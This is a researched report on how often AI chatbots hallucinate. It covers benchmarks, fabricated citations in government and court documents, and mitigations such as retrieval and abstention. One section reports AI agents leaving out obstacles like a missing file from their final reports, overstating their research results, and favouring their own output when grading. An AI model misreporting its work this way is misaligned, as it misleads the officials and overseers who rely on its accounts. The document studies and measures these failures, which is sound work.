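Closed-book scores are a poor guide to how well a model summarises a cable. To test summarising, testers give the model a document and look for faithfulness errors. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has models summarise a set of articles and uses another model to check each summary against its article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain something the article does not support. Voss cites July 2026 rates of 7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT 5.4, 5 per cent for a model from the French company Mistral and 3.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older and cheaper than GPT 5.4.

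These rates are far below most closed-book ones because the model is given the source text. They are still large for an organisation that handles a lot of text. If they held for the State Department's 6,300 cables a day, which nobody has shown, between about 200 and 440 summaries a day would contain an unsupported statement. The rates also don't measure how serious the mistakes are. A summary that changes "may resign" to "will resign" counts the same as one that adds a harmless adjective.

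A model could do well on a test of unsupported claims by writing very little. FACTS Grounding, a test from Google DeepMind, therefore first checks whether the reply does what the user wanted. Several judge models then decide whether the supplied document supports everything in the reply, and a reply has to pass both checks.

Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, is closer to professional work. It has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, in which agents produce the kind of documents a lawyer would. Three judge models grade each document against a list of requirements and the source files. A document that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A court or a minister's office would react similarly.

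Other tests of office work are less strict. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15 per cent of the Intelligence Index, gives agents long business projects with thousands of source files. For its requirement-by-requirement grading, a model receives the finished work but not the source files. Its instructions are to judge citations by whether they are present, specific and well formed. An invented reference could therefore pass if it is properly formatted, so a high score for knowledge work does not establish that the references are real.

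### Questions about things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on invented names and terms. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names and terms into 62,411 new ones, including the "Delta Air train crash" and the "Polish Amarante municipal election", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Anything a model states about the rest is almost certainly false, so the test needs no list of right answers. A web search suggested that 4.6 per cent of a sample might exist, but removing those did not change the findings. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of all questions on which the model does not abstain.

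The rate depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, failed to abstain on only 6 per cent of the invented technical terms when asked whether the term existed, but on 42 per cent when asked what it meant. An analyst who misremembers the name of a treaty and asks when it came into force is likely to run into the same problem, because the question implies that the treaty exists.

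Specialised training did not reliably help. A version of the Mistral 7B model adapted to legal text failed to abstain on 90 per cent of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64 per cent for the general model. A medical version of Gemma 3 did much better than the original, failing to abstain 47 per cent of the time instead of 90. A department that trains a model on its own vocabulary could get either result and would have to test the model to find out which.

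These results probably carry over to obscure facts. Jung and Gonen found that models' abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with their rates on rare concepts, but only 0.31 with their rates on common ones. Some of the models with the best results were simply cautious and also declined more questions about real things. Abstaining replies can also contain falsehoods. Of the 64 abstaining replies the researchers checked by hand, 11 included a false statement about something related.

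The study left out the strongest current models and tested models without web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often abstain correctly, since a search for an invented name finds nothing. However, they note that safety and privacy concerns can rule out searching in fields such as national security. A chatbot on a secret network would instead have to search the department's own files and find no match for the name.

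*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between being wrong about the subject itself and being wrong about its details. The model writes an overview of a person, organisation or work in about 200 words and has to include three particular facts. Software first compares the overview with the subject's Wikipedia description to see whether it is about the right thing, and only then checks the facts. The distinction is useful for a reviewer because a biography that confuses two officials with the same name is worthless, while one with the wrong birthplace needs a single correction.

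The automatic checks in that test agreed with human judges 79 per cent of the time on the subject and 88 per cent of the time on the facts. Most large tests now depend on automatic marking. A checker that disagrees with people on a fifth of cases can still separate good models from bad ones, but it cannot reliably measure an error rate of 2 or 3 per cent.

### Developers' own estimates and the GPT-6 Astra figures

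The tests described so far use questions written for the purpose. Developers can also estimate how often their models are wrong in ordinary use, because they can see what people ask. For its GPT-5 system card (2025), a technical report published with the model, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a model with web access look for errors in the replies. Compared with the older o3, GPT-5 with extended reasoning had a 65 per cent lower share of factual claims that were wrong and a 78 per cent lower share of replies with at least one major error.

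Both figures describe the same conversations, though a reader could easily mistake them for conflicting results. Counting by reply usually gives a higher error rate than counting by claim. If each claim has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a reply with 20 claims has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. Estimates of this kind are more realistic than those based on exam questions about coal coke, but they cover only what the public asks ChatGPT, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

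Outsiders may learn little about a developer's own figures, as an episode in September 2026 showed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Early copies from 3 September listed Astra's hallucination rate on an internal OpenAI test as 4.2 per cent. By 5.20 that afternoon the listed rate was 2 per cent, and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. By the following evening OpenAI had restored both original figures.

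A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson added that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. That reasonably explains why scores change before a launch, but if the noise is a few points, the test cannot distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from one of 4.2, and OpenAI should not have published either figure without a margin of error. The rates for both models also fell by similar amounts, which might point to a change in the questions or the marking more than to chance, although OpenAI has not confirmed this.

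Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card has "barely any details" about the test and does not give the number of questions. With 500 questions, a measured rate of 4.2 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, so a second run could come out near 2 per cent even if nothing had changed. With 5,000 questions, the margin is about 0.6 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for a result near 2 per cent.

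Astra's 4.2 per cent is unrelated to the identical figure that Voss gives for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's is a share of the questions it missed on a public test of expert knowledge, while Astra's comes from a private test that OpenAI has hardly described.

### False reports about a model's own work

Agents can also misreport what they have done. An agent might state that it checked every file in a folder when one of the files would not open. Users can find this error only in the record of the agent's actions, which few of them read. Checking a reference book or the documents themselves would not reveal it.

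Before releasing its November 2026 models, OpenAI tested them for unwanted behaviour. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of these alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had stopped them from finishing, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions.

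Suppose an agent has to add up spare parts across twelve depots, but the file for one depot is missing. It reports the total for the other eleven without mentioning the missing file. The arithmetic is correct and every number has a source, so a check of the stated facts would find no errors. But the officer who reads the total will assume it covers all twelve depots and may order parts that the twelfth depot already has.

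Models can also exaggerate how well their work turned out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, which Epoch could tell because it had the human method for comparison. An official who gives an agent an open-ended research task usually has no such comparison, and the next reader may see only the write-up.

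Having a model grade the work is not a safe workaround. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Nobody has combined these findings into a single rate comparable to the ones for factual questions. This would be hard to do, because how often an agent leaves problems out of its report depends on how often it runs into them, for example when a file is missing. A fair test would have to plant obstacles and count how often the final report mentions them.

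### What the tests leave out for governments

None of the public tests described here uses government records. AA-Omniscience includes questions on public policy and taxation, but defence, diplomacy and intelligence are not among its six fields. There appear to be no published error rates for summaries of diplomatic cables, military supply records or intelligence reports. This is partly because a department cannot publish secret documents as test material, and even an unclassified test loses value once developers can train on it. But a department could run a test privately and publish only the error rate, the number of items and the marking method.

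Public rankings may not reliably predict how well a model will do a particular organisation's work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index of benchmarks. But Hong found that when Epoch's staff graded the two models by hand on Epoch's own tasks, Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. No model fully met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Epoch is a small research group and its tasks are unlike a ministry's, but any department could run a similar test using past requests for which it already has a good answer.

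PhantomBench would be fairly easy to adapt too, because Jung and Gonen's software can make invented names from any list of real ones. A defence ministry could start with the names of its own programmes and bases, and of foreign military units. It would have to check the invented names against its internal records, since a codename that never appears on the public web may still belong to a real secret programme. It should also include real names in the test, because otherwise a chatbot that declined every question would get a perfect score.

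Such a test has to be large enough to support its conclusion. If a chatbot makes no mistakes on 300 typical questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Distinguishing a model with a 2 per cent error rate from one with a 4 per cent rate takes more than 1,100 questions per model. These numbers are manageable when marking is automatic. But if only a few cleared specialists can read the documents, marking several thousand summaries by hand would take months, and the developer might well have replaced the model by then.

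The test should also cover the whole service that staff use. AA-Omniscience tests a model alone, without the system prompt, search tools and document collections of a platform such as GenAI.mil. These additions can prevent some errors and introduce others, so a model may hallucinate more or less often on the platform than it did in the public test.

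## Fabricated material in official documents and decisions

Because no error rates are published, the public learns about chatbots' mistakes in government documents mostly when someone, usually an outsider, looks up a reference or quotation and finds it is false. One recent and unusually well-documented incident concerns US grants for preventing teenage pregnancy.

### The health department's grant notices

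On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) opened a new competition for grants under the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. By law, about three quarters of the programme's $101 million pays for repeating projects that rigorous evaluation has already shown to work (Tier 1). The rest pays for developing and testing new projects (Tier 2). According to Public Citizen's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026), written for the groups that later sued, HHS directed applicants in both tiers to promote "body literacy", which roughly means understanding how a healthy body works. The department claimed that girls who learn it "are much more likely to remain abstinent compared to their body-illiterate peers".

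HHS needed evidence for that claim, especially in Tier 1, but little was available. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) points out that the department itself conceded a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". The two notices, one for each tier, cited seven articles in total.

On 4 July a legal assistant working for the plaintiffs looked for all seven references. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, described the search in a sworn declaration attached to Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The assistant first pasted each reference into Google and found exact matches for two. For the other five, she checked the journal issue or website named in the reference, then searched the authors' publication lists and academic databases.

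| Article as cited by HHS | Where HHS said it appeared | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, on unintended pregnancy | American Journal of Public Health, 2012 | No such article |
| Klaus, on abstinence and fertility awareness | Life Issues Institute, 2004 | No such article |
| Polis and Zabin, on missed conception | Contraception, 2012 | Similar title in another journal |
| Manhart, on overlapping sexual partners | American Journal of Public Health, 2011 | Similar title in another journal |
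| Sinai, on fertility-based family planning | Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health, 2012 | Similar title in another journal |
| O'Donnell, on defining health promotion | American Journal of Health Promotion, 2009 | Exact match |
| Hebert-Beirne, on a pelvic health course | Journal of Pediatric and Adolescent Gynecology, 2017 | Exact match |

The Hall reference gave pages 1 to 8 of an issue whose page numbers start at 388. According to the plaintiffs, the real articles that nearly match three of the other references do not support what HHS cited them for. Manhart's real title ends "Among Urban 18-39-Year-Olds", but the HHS version ends "Among Adolescents", which presents a study of adults as evidence about teenagers. The Tier 1 notice, which legally requires the stronger evidence, cited six of the seven articles, including all five defective ones.

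On 19 August, in *Hennepin County v. HHS*, Judge Christopher Cooper granted part of the plaintiffs' request. He wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" relied on studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support" the department's claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to Crosscheck, the comment is on page 46 of the 61-page opinion.

AI use is probably the best explanation for the faulty references, but this evidence does not prove it. Cooper's sentence mentions a hallmark, which is a typical sign, but does not identify a tool or anyone who used one. Talmor's declaration compares references with journals, which can establish that a reference is wrong but not how it came to be wrong. Someone at HHS could have copied the list from an unreliable paper or written it from memory. However, a model that stores titles poorly would be expected to attach real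 authors to slightly wrong titles in the wrong journals. A request for studies showing that body literacy delays sex also implies that such studies exist, and that kind of premise made invented answers more likely in Jung and Gonen's tests. Proof would require an admission, a record of someone's chatbot use or a trace left in the file. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that HHS did not answer a request for comment from the Washington Post.

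The headline of Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant* (2026) overstates the result. Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) only stopped HHS from implementing the new policy until a final ruling. Two weeks before the competition's critics went to court, HHS had cancelled 53 of the programme's 66 active grants. Common Dreams reports that Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants, worth about $67 million, because it was unclear whether he had the authority to do so.

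The false references were also a smaller part of the case than the coverage suggests. Cooper mainly found that HHS had probably imposed conditions that Congress did not intend, or that were unreasonable or unexplained. Two weeks later, government lawyers had to distinguish the ruling in another lawsuit, and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026) describes it as a case about notices that disqualified applicants and about mass cancellations. One plaintiff, Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, had announced ten redundancies after losing its grant, but these did not result from the invented articles. The articles appeared in the notices for new applicants, while HHS's cancellation letters objected to the content of existing courses. The false references did undermine the department's claim to have reasons for its policy.

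The plaintiffs then asked the court on 2 September to hold the programme's funds, and both sides were still filing arguments about it in mid-September, according to Georgetown Law's list of documents in the case.

### Reports and policies

HHS had an earlier case in May 2025, when a commission led by its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "MAHA report" ("Make America Healthy Again") on children's health. Vohnoutka cites a count of at least 21 dead links among the first version's 522 footnotes, and reports that several of the studies cited in that version did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist named as the author of one of these studies, told reporters she had not written it.

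The evidence of AI use is stronger here than in the grant notices. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to references and that people have no reason to type. The marker shows that someone used ChatGPT to gather references, but not that it wrote any of the report. The White House called the errors formatting problems, and the commission issued a corrected version within days, according to Hooper Lundy's *Make Our Children Healthy Again Report Released* (2025). The same department published the grant notices thirteen months later, so it evidently still wasn't checking every reference, even after the public embarrassment.

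Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) describes a June 2025 HHS report to Congress on vaccines that relied on unpublished work and misdescribed other studies. People can misuse studies in these ways without AI, so such problems in an HHS document don't necessarily mean that a chatbot was used.

Australia's federal employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had already accepted and published the report when Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague whose field he knew. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, in which it disclosed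 that it had used an OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee.

The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. If the recommendations stayed the same after losing so many references, those references had not been supporting them, and a reader of the first version could not have known this.

Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five such cases from around the world for the news site Rest of World. One of the better-known recent cases is South Africa's draft national AI policy, which the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew in April 2026 after journalists found that some of its references were fictitious. Malatsi thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated references without checking them. This is an inference, like Cooper's comment, although Malatsi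 was better placed to ask the policy's drafters.

In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI to find references for a draft policy on mobile phones in schools. Reporters at the Alaska Beacon found that four of the six studies cited did not appear to exist. Bishop told them the document was an early draft and that she had sent corrected references to the state board of education before the vote, but some of the false material was still in the version the board approved.

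### Tools that staff use every day

In all these cases an outsider found the error in a published document. Accounts from inside agencies are rarer. In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration, the HHS agency that approves medicines for sale in the United States, gave its staff an assistant called Elsa. The following month, current and former officials told CNN that Elsa was useful for meeting notes and email templates but sometimes invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One said anything staff didn't have time to double-check was unreliable. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, replied that he had not heard those particular concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary.

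These recollections are anonymous, and there is no count of how many answers were wrong. No decision on a medicine appears to have relied on a study that Elsa invented. But the accounts describe errors that staff caught in time, which published incidents leave out. An agency that recorded such errors could compare the number caught with the number missed.

Pentagon officials draft reports to Congress with GenAI.mil, and these reports have more critical readers. The headline of Hale's article about them quotes the words "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". No error in these reports appears to be publicly known, but that is weak evidence that they are accurate. To find an error, someone would first have to learn which reports the chatbot helped to write, and then check figures whose sources may be in internal Pentagon records. A wrong number of spare parts is therefore much harder to spot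 than an invented journal article.

### Wrong advice to the public

People also ask chatbots how to deal with the government and act on the answers without anyone reviewing them. In August 2025 a Spanish traveller, Mery Caldass, and her partner missed a flight to Puerto Rico. She said in a video afterwards that she had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa, and it had said no. The answer she described was correct for a short visit to US territory, but it left out the travel authorisation that Spanish tourists must apply for online, and the couple had not applied.

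A government's own chatbot can misstate the law. New York City launched one in 2023 to help people run businesses. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup found it telling users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing assistance, both of which are illegal in the city. It is unclear whether anyone acted on these answers. A business owner who did would probably have learned of the mistake from a complaint or a fine, and might never have mentioned the chatbot.

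### Court filings and rulings

Courts produce the most detailed accounts of how a false reference got into a document, because judges can order people to explain what happened. One account comes from a lawsuit over a Minnesota law against deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) in elections. In November 2024 the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o while drafting it. He said he had left notes in the text reminding himself to add references, and that the model had supplied some. Two of the cited articles did not exist, and a third reference named the wrong authors.

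Hancock did not check the references. Ellison's office filed the declaration and later told the court it had not known that any of the references were fake. Opposing lawyers found the fake ones. By then the deadline had passed, so Ellison had to ask permission to file a corrected version. The judge refused and excluded the entire declaration. The state lost expert evidence that, as far as anyone has shown, was sound apart from those references.

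Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors. Neals's ruling contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Wingate's order, which temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools, named parties who had nothing to do with the case. Both judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT against office policy, and a clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help write a draft. Both offices issued the drafts before completing their own procedures for checking rulings.

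The evidence about government lawyers is less clear. A district attorney's office in Nevada County, California, acknowledged in 2025 that a prosecutor had used AI for a filing with false citations. Raw Story's *Legal experts taken aback as judge catches ICE lawyers citing non-existent cases* describes a more recent case, in which Judge Nancy Brasel criticised a brief by lawyers for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains and deports migrants, in a ruling on detention in Minnesota. However, the decision that the article names, *Planned Parenthood v. Rounds*, is real, and the lawyers had cited it twice for statements that do not appear in it. Either a chatbot or a hurried lawyer could have made those errors.

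Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI. It held about 500 cases in November 2025 and more than 1,200 by April 2026, about 800 of them from the United States. Most involve people representing themselves or lawyers in private practice. Charlotin includes a case only if a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on such material. The database therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, and those that the other side noticed but the judge did not mention.

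### What incident counts can measure

The number of known cases depends on how many documents people write with AI, what share of those contain invented material, and what share of the inventions somebody exposes, so people reading the news cannot infer the error rate from the number of cases alone. If a government produces 10,000 such documents a year, 1 per cent contain an invented reference, and outsiders expose one in twenty of those, five cases become public. If the government produces only 1,000 documents but 10 per cent contain an invented reference, the same exposure rate again produces five public cases, although the error rate is ten times higher.

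None of the three numbers is available for any government. Charlotin's total more than doubled in five months, probably because filings got worse, more people used chatbots to write them, and judges learned to look up citations.

How likely an error is to be exposed also depends heavily on what kind it is. Anyone can check online whether an article is missing from a journal, and the legal assistant in the HHS case found in a day that seven cited articles were missing. Someone has to read a real article to discover that it does not support a claim. Nobody appears to have publicly disputed the two HHS references that turned out to exist, but a matching title does not establish that the article supports the notice. Readers need the original document to discover that a summary has changed its meaning, and outsiders usually cannot get the original if it is internal. Invented references are therefore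 probably over-represented among known cases, and changes of meaning are probably under-represented.

Opponents in a lawsuit have a strong motive to check documents for fabricated material, and so do journalists investigating a controversial minister. Routine internal memos have no such readers, and classified memos have very few readers of any kind. No incidents are known on secret networks, but this would be expected whether the error rate there is high or low.

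In these cases, fabricated material got past reviewers who had good reason to catch it, including a consultancy with its fee at stake, a state attorney general's office and two federal judges. The check that failed often required little effort. The cases can't show how often reviewers succeed. Measuring that requires experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

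A department could estimate its own rate of fabricated material without waiting for incidents. GenAI.mil and similar platforms can log who used them and for what, so an inspector could take a random sample of finished documents that staff wrote with the chatbot and check every reference and figure against its source. Checking a second sample of documents written without the chatbot would show how much of the error existed before chatbots were introduced.

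## Retrieval, abstention and human checking

An inspector's sample would show a department how often its chatbot is wrong. To lower that rate, the department can give the model documents to answer from, let it decline some questions, run software that flags doubtful answers, and have staff check the rest.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Officials have been most hopeful about retrieval. John Beieler, a senior science official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, wanted to ground models in intelligence reporting and "things that exist", Breaking Defense reported in 2024.

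Before anyone asks a question, software builds an index of the documents. It splits them into passages and usually converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for passages with similar meanings. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer, and either the model or a separate program adds citations.

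Bad source material in the index can lead a model to give misleading answers. Stephen Wallace, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's information systems agency, told a conference in 2024 that his staff had quickly got a model to hallucinate by feeding it bad data. An out-of-date regulation in the index would cause a similar problem, because the model could mislead the reader even if it quoted the regulation accurately.

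The search can also return passages that merely look relevant. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked the legal research product Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who acted under a mistaken belief. The product relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case by a different judge, probably because one party was named William Luther and its short text contained the word "judge" nine times.

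Even when the right passage is in its input, the model can misread it or fall back on what it learned in training. Citations can then hide the mistake. Magesh and colleagues noticed that a Westlaw product sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after the model wrote the text, leaving out any case that Westlaw's database marked as bad law. If so, a feature meant to exclude bad cases removed the reader's best clue that the statement was wrong.

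### Tests of legal research tools

A Thomson Reuters executive claimed in early 2024 that retrieval cut hallucinations in Westlaw's product "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested such claims with 202 questions registered in advance, including bar exam questions, points on which courts disagree, simple facts about cases, and questions with a false premise. The researchers marked every answer by hand and counted a response as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said.

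Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 per cent. Thomson Reuters' other product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17 per cent, but it gave incomplete responses to 62 per cent, largely because it could search only a small collection of articles. Nearly half of its complete responses contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Restricting a chatbot to a small, trusted collection therefore made it answer less often without making its answers dependable.

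The mistakes were often hard to see. Westlaw's product cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61 per cent of the product's hallucinations, often when the documents it had found seemed relevant. A better search engine would therefore have fixed only some of them. Poor retrieval mattered more for Lexis+ AI, contributing to 47 per cent of its hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

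These figures are now out of date. LLRX, a legal research site, points out that the study does not cover Protégé and CoCounsel, which LexisNexis and Westlaw released in 2025. The questions were also deliberately hard, so even in 2024 the rates did not reflect lawyers' everyday use of the tools.

The software did better in a later comparison. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians marked answers to 200 research questions without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT and three specialist products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, while practising lawyers who worked without generative AI scored 69. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80 per cent, equal to the average of the specialist products, but those products cited better sources. Every participant except ChatGPT did much worse when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

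Vals AI had a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested, and let companies withdraw their products before publication. Its marking also favoured long answers, which probably lowered the lawyers' scores somewhat. The result is still useful, because a department should find out how many mistakes its staff make without a chatbot before rejecting one for making mistakes.

### News answers and web search

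Chatbots with web search have a much messier collection to search. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test them for its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in May and June 2025, then rated 2,709 answers.

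They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. That figure includes missing context and opinions presented as fact, so it is not a hallucination rate. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems, 20 per cent, is a closer measure. Sourcing was the most common weakness, at 31 per cent, but Gemini raised that average considerably. It had serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24 per cent.

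The test was somewhat artificial, because the journalists asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. But they did report that, on the BBC's questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent.

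The assistants had more trouble with changing events than with settled facts. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Much of what a foreign ministry wants to know also concerns changing events. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

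Answers can become more accurate and harder to check at the same time. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes a test of the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The AI company Oumi ran the short factual questions from SimpleQA through Google twice. The summaries were right 85 per cent of the time in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model. But the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 per cent. Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 to 40 per cent.

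Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Oumi also used AI for the marking, which adds its own mistakes. But these problems affected both rounds, so they do not obviously explain why the links got worse.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, checked citations on a much larger scale. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search, and compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. In 30.6 per cent of cases, the model's sentence distorted the page or had no basis in it. A Claude Haiku model had the lowest rate of such errors, at 12.3 per cent, but 30.1 per cent of its sources were of an unsuitable type, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. GPT-5 had a higher error rate, at 42.3 per cent, but only 8 per cent of its sources were unsuitable.

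The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the researchers could retrieve only 58 per cent of the cited pages and used a small, older model for grading, although it agreed well with human graders on a sample. The difference between the two models is probably too large for these limitations to explain. A department that limits retrieval to its own files can choose suitable sources, but it still needs a model that reports them faithfully.

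### Answering without reading the source

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied how models use search results when answering questions. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company figures and warnings on drug labels. A model would give the new value if it used its search results properly and the old one if it relied on its training.

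The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with its normal web search. In 53.6 per cent of the cases where it searched, Luna opened no pages and answered from the short extracts in the results list. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna searched once, opened nothing and said that he was, citing PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

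Search still improved accuracy greatly. Luna correctly answered 23 per cent of a set of open questions without search, and 93.5 per cent of the open questions it attempted with search.

To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six other set-ups identical saved search results. Answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4 per cent of the time, against 1.3 per cent when the model had opened a page and cited it. This gap does not prove that reading helps, because the questions on which models skip reading might differ from those on which they read. A smaller experiment gives better evidence that it does. Google's Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put that page into its input.

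The much smaller Qwen3-8B still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims after reading the page, down from 16 without it. Walters and colleagues examined the model's internal layers as it named a footballer's club. When it answered wrongly, the new club ranked above the old one in some earlier layers, but the old one ranked higher by the final layers. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to override what it had learned in training.

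Some improvements take little effort. Repeating the full question after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures on one type of task. A department could also log whether its chatbot opened the documents it cited, and give it short documents in full instead of extracts.

### Abstention and confidence thresholds

A chatbot should decline questions that its files cannot answer, and the simplest method is to instruct it to. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested this on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions, some of which could not be answered from the supplied text. The instruction cut GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate from 38 per cent to zero, although the model also declined one of the ten questions it should have answered. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction less reliably, answering 38 of a separate set of 100 questions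 that had no supporting text.

A department can also filter answers with software outside the model. The software estimates the probability that a draft answer is correct and shows the answer only if the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. Terven and colleagues built two such filters for Qwen3-14B, an open model, and tested them on short factual questions without retrieval.

The simpler filter prompts the model to judge whether its own draft is true and compares the model's scores for the tokens "True" and "False". These scores are usually overconfident, so the researchers adjusted them using 500 questions with known answers. The second filter, a learned selector, is a copy of the model with some added parameters. The researchers trained it on 8,000 draft answers labelled right or wrong.

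The table shows results averaged across thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent and scaled to 1,000 questions. The training questions and a separate test set came from TriviaQA. NQ-Open is a different collection that was not used to train the filters.

| Test and method | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, threshold stated in the prompt | 794 | 341 | 42.9% |
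| TriviaQA, simple filter | 202 | 46 | 23.0% |
| TriviaQA, learned selector | 309 | 45 | 14.5% |
| NQ-Open, threshold stated in the prompt | 571 | 423 | 74.1% |
| NQ-Open, simple filter | 107 | 68 | 63.6% |
| NQ-Open, learned selector | 95 | 41 | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector let through about as many wrong answers as the simple filter but over 100 more correct ones. It still left nearly 700 of every 1,000 questions unanswered, including many for which the draft answer would have been correct.

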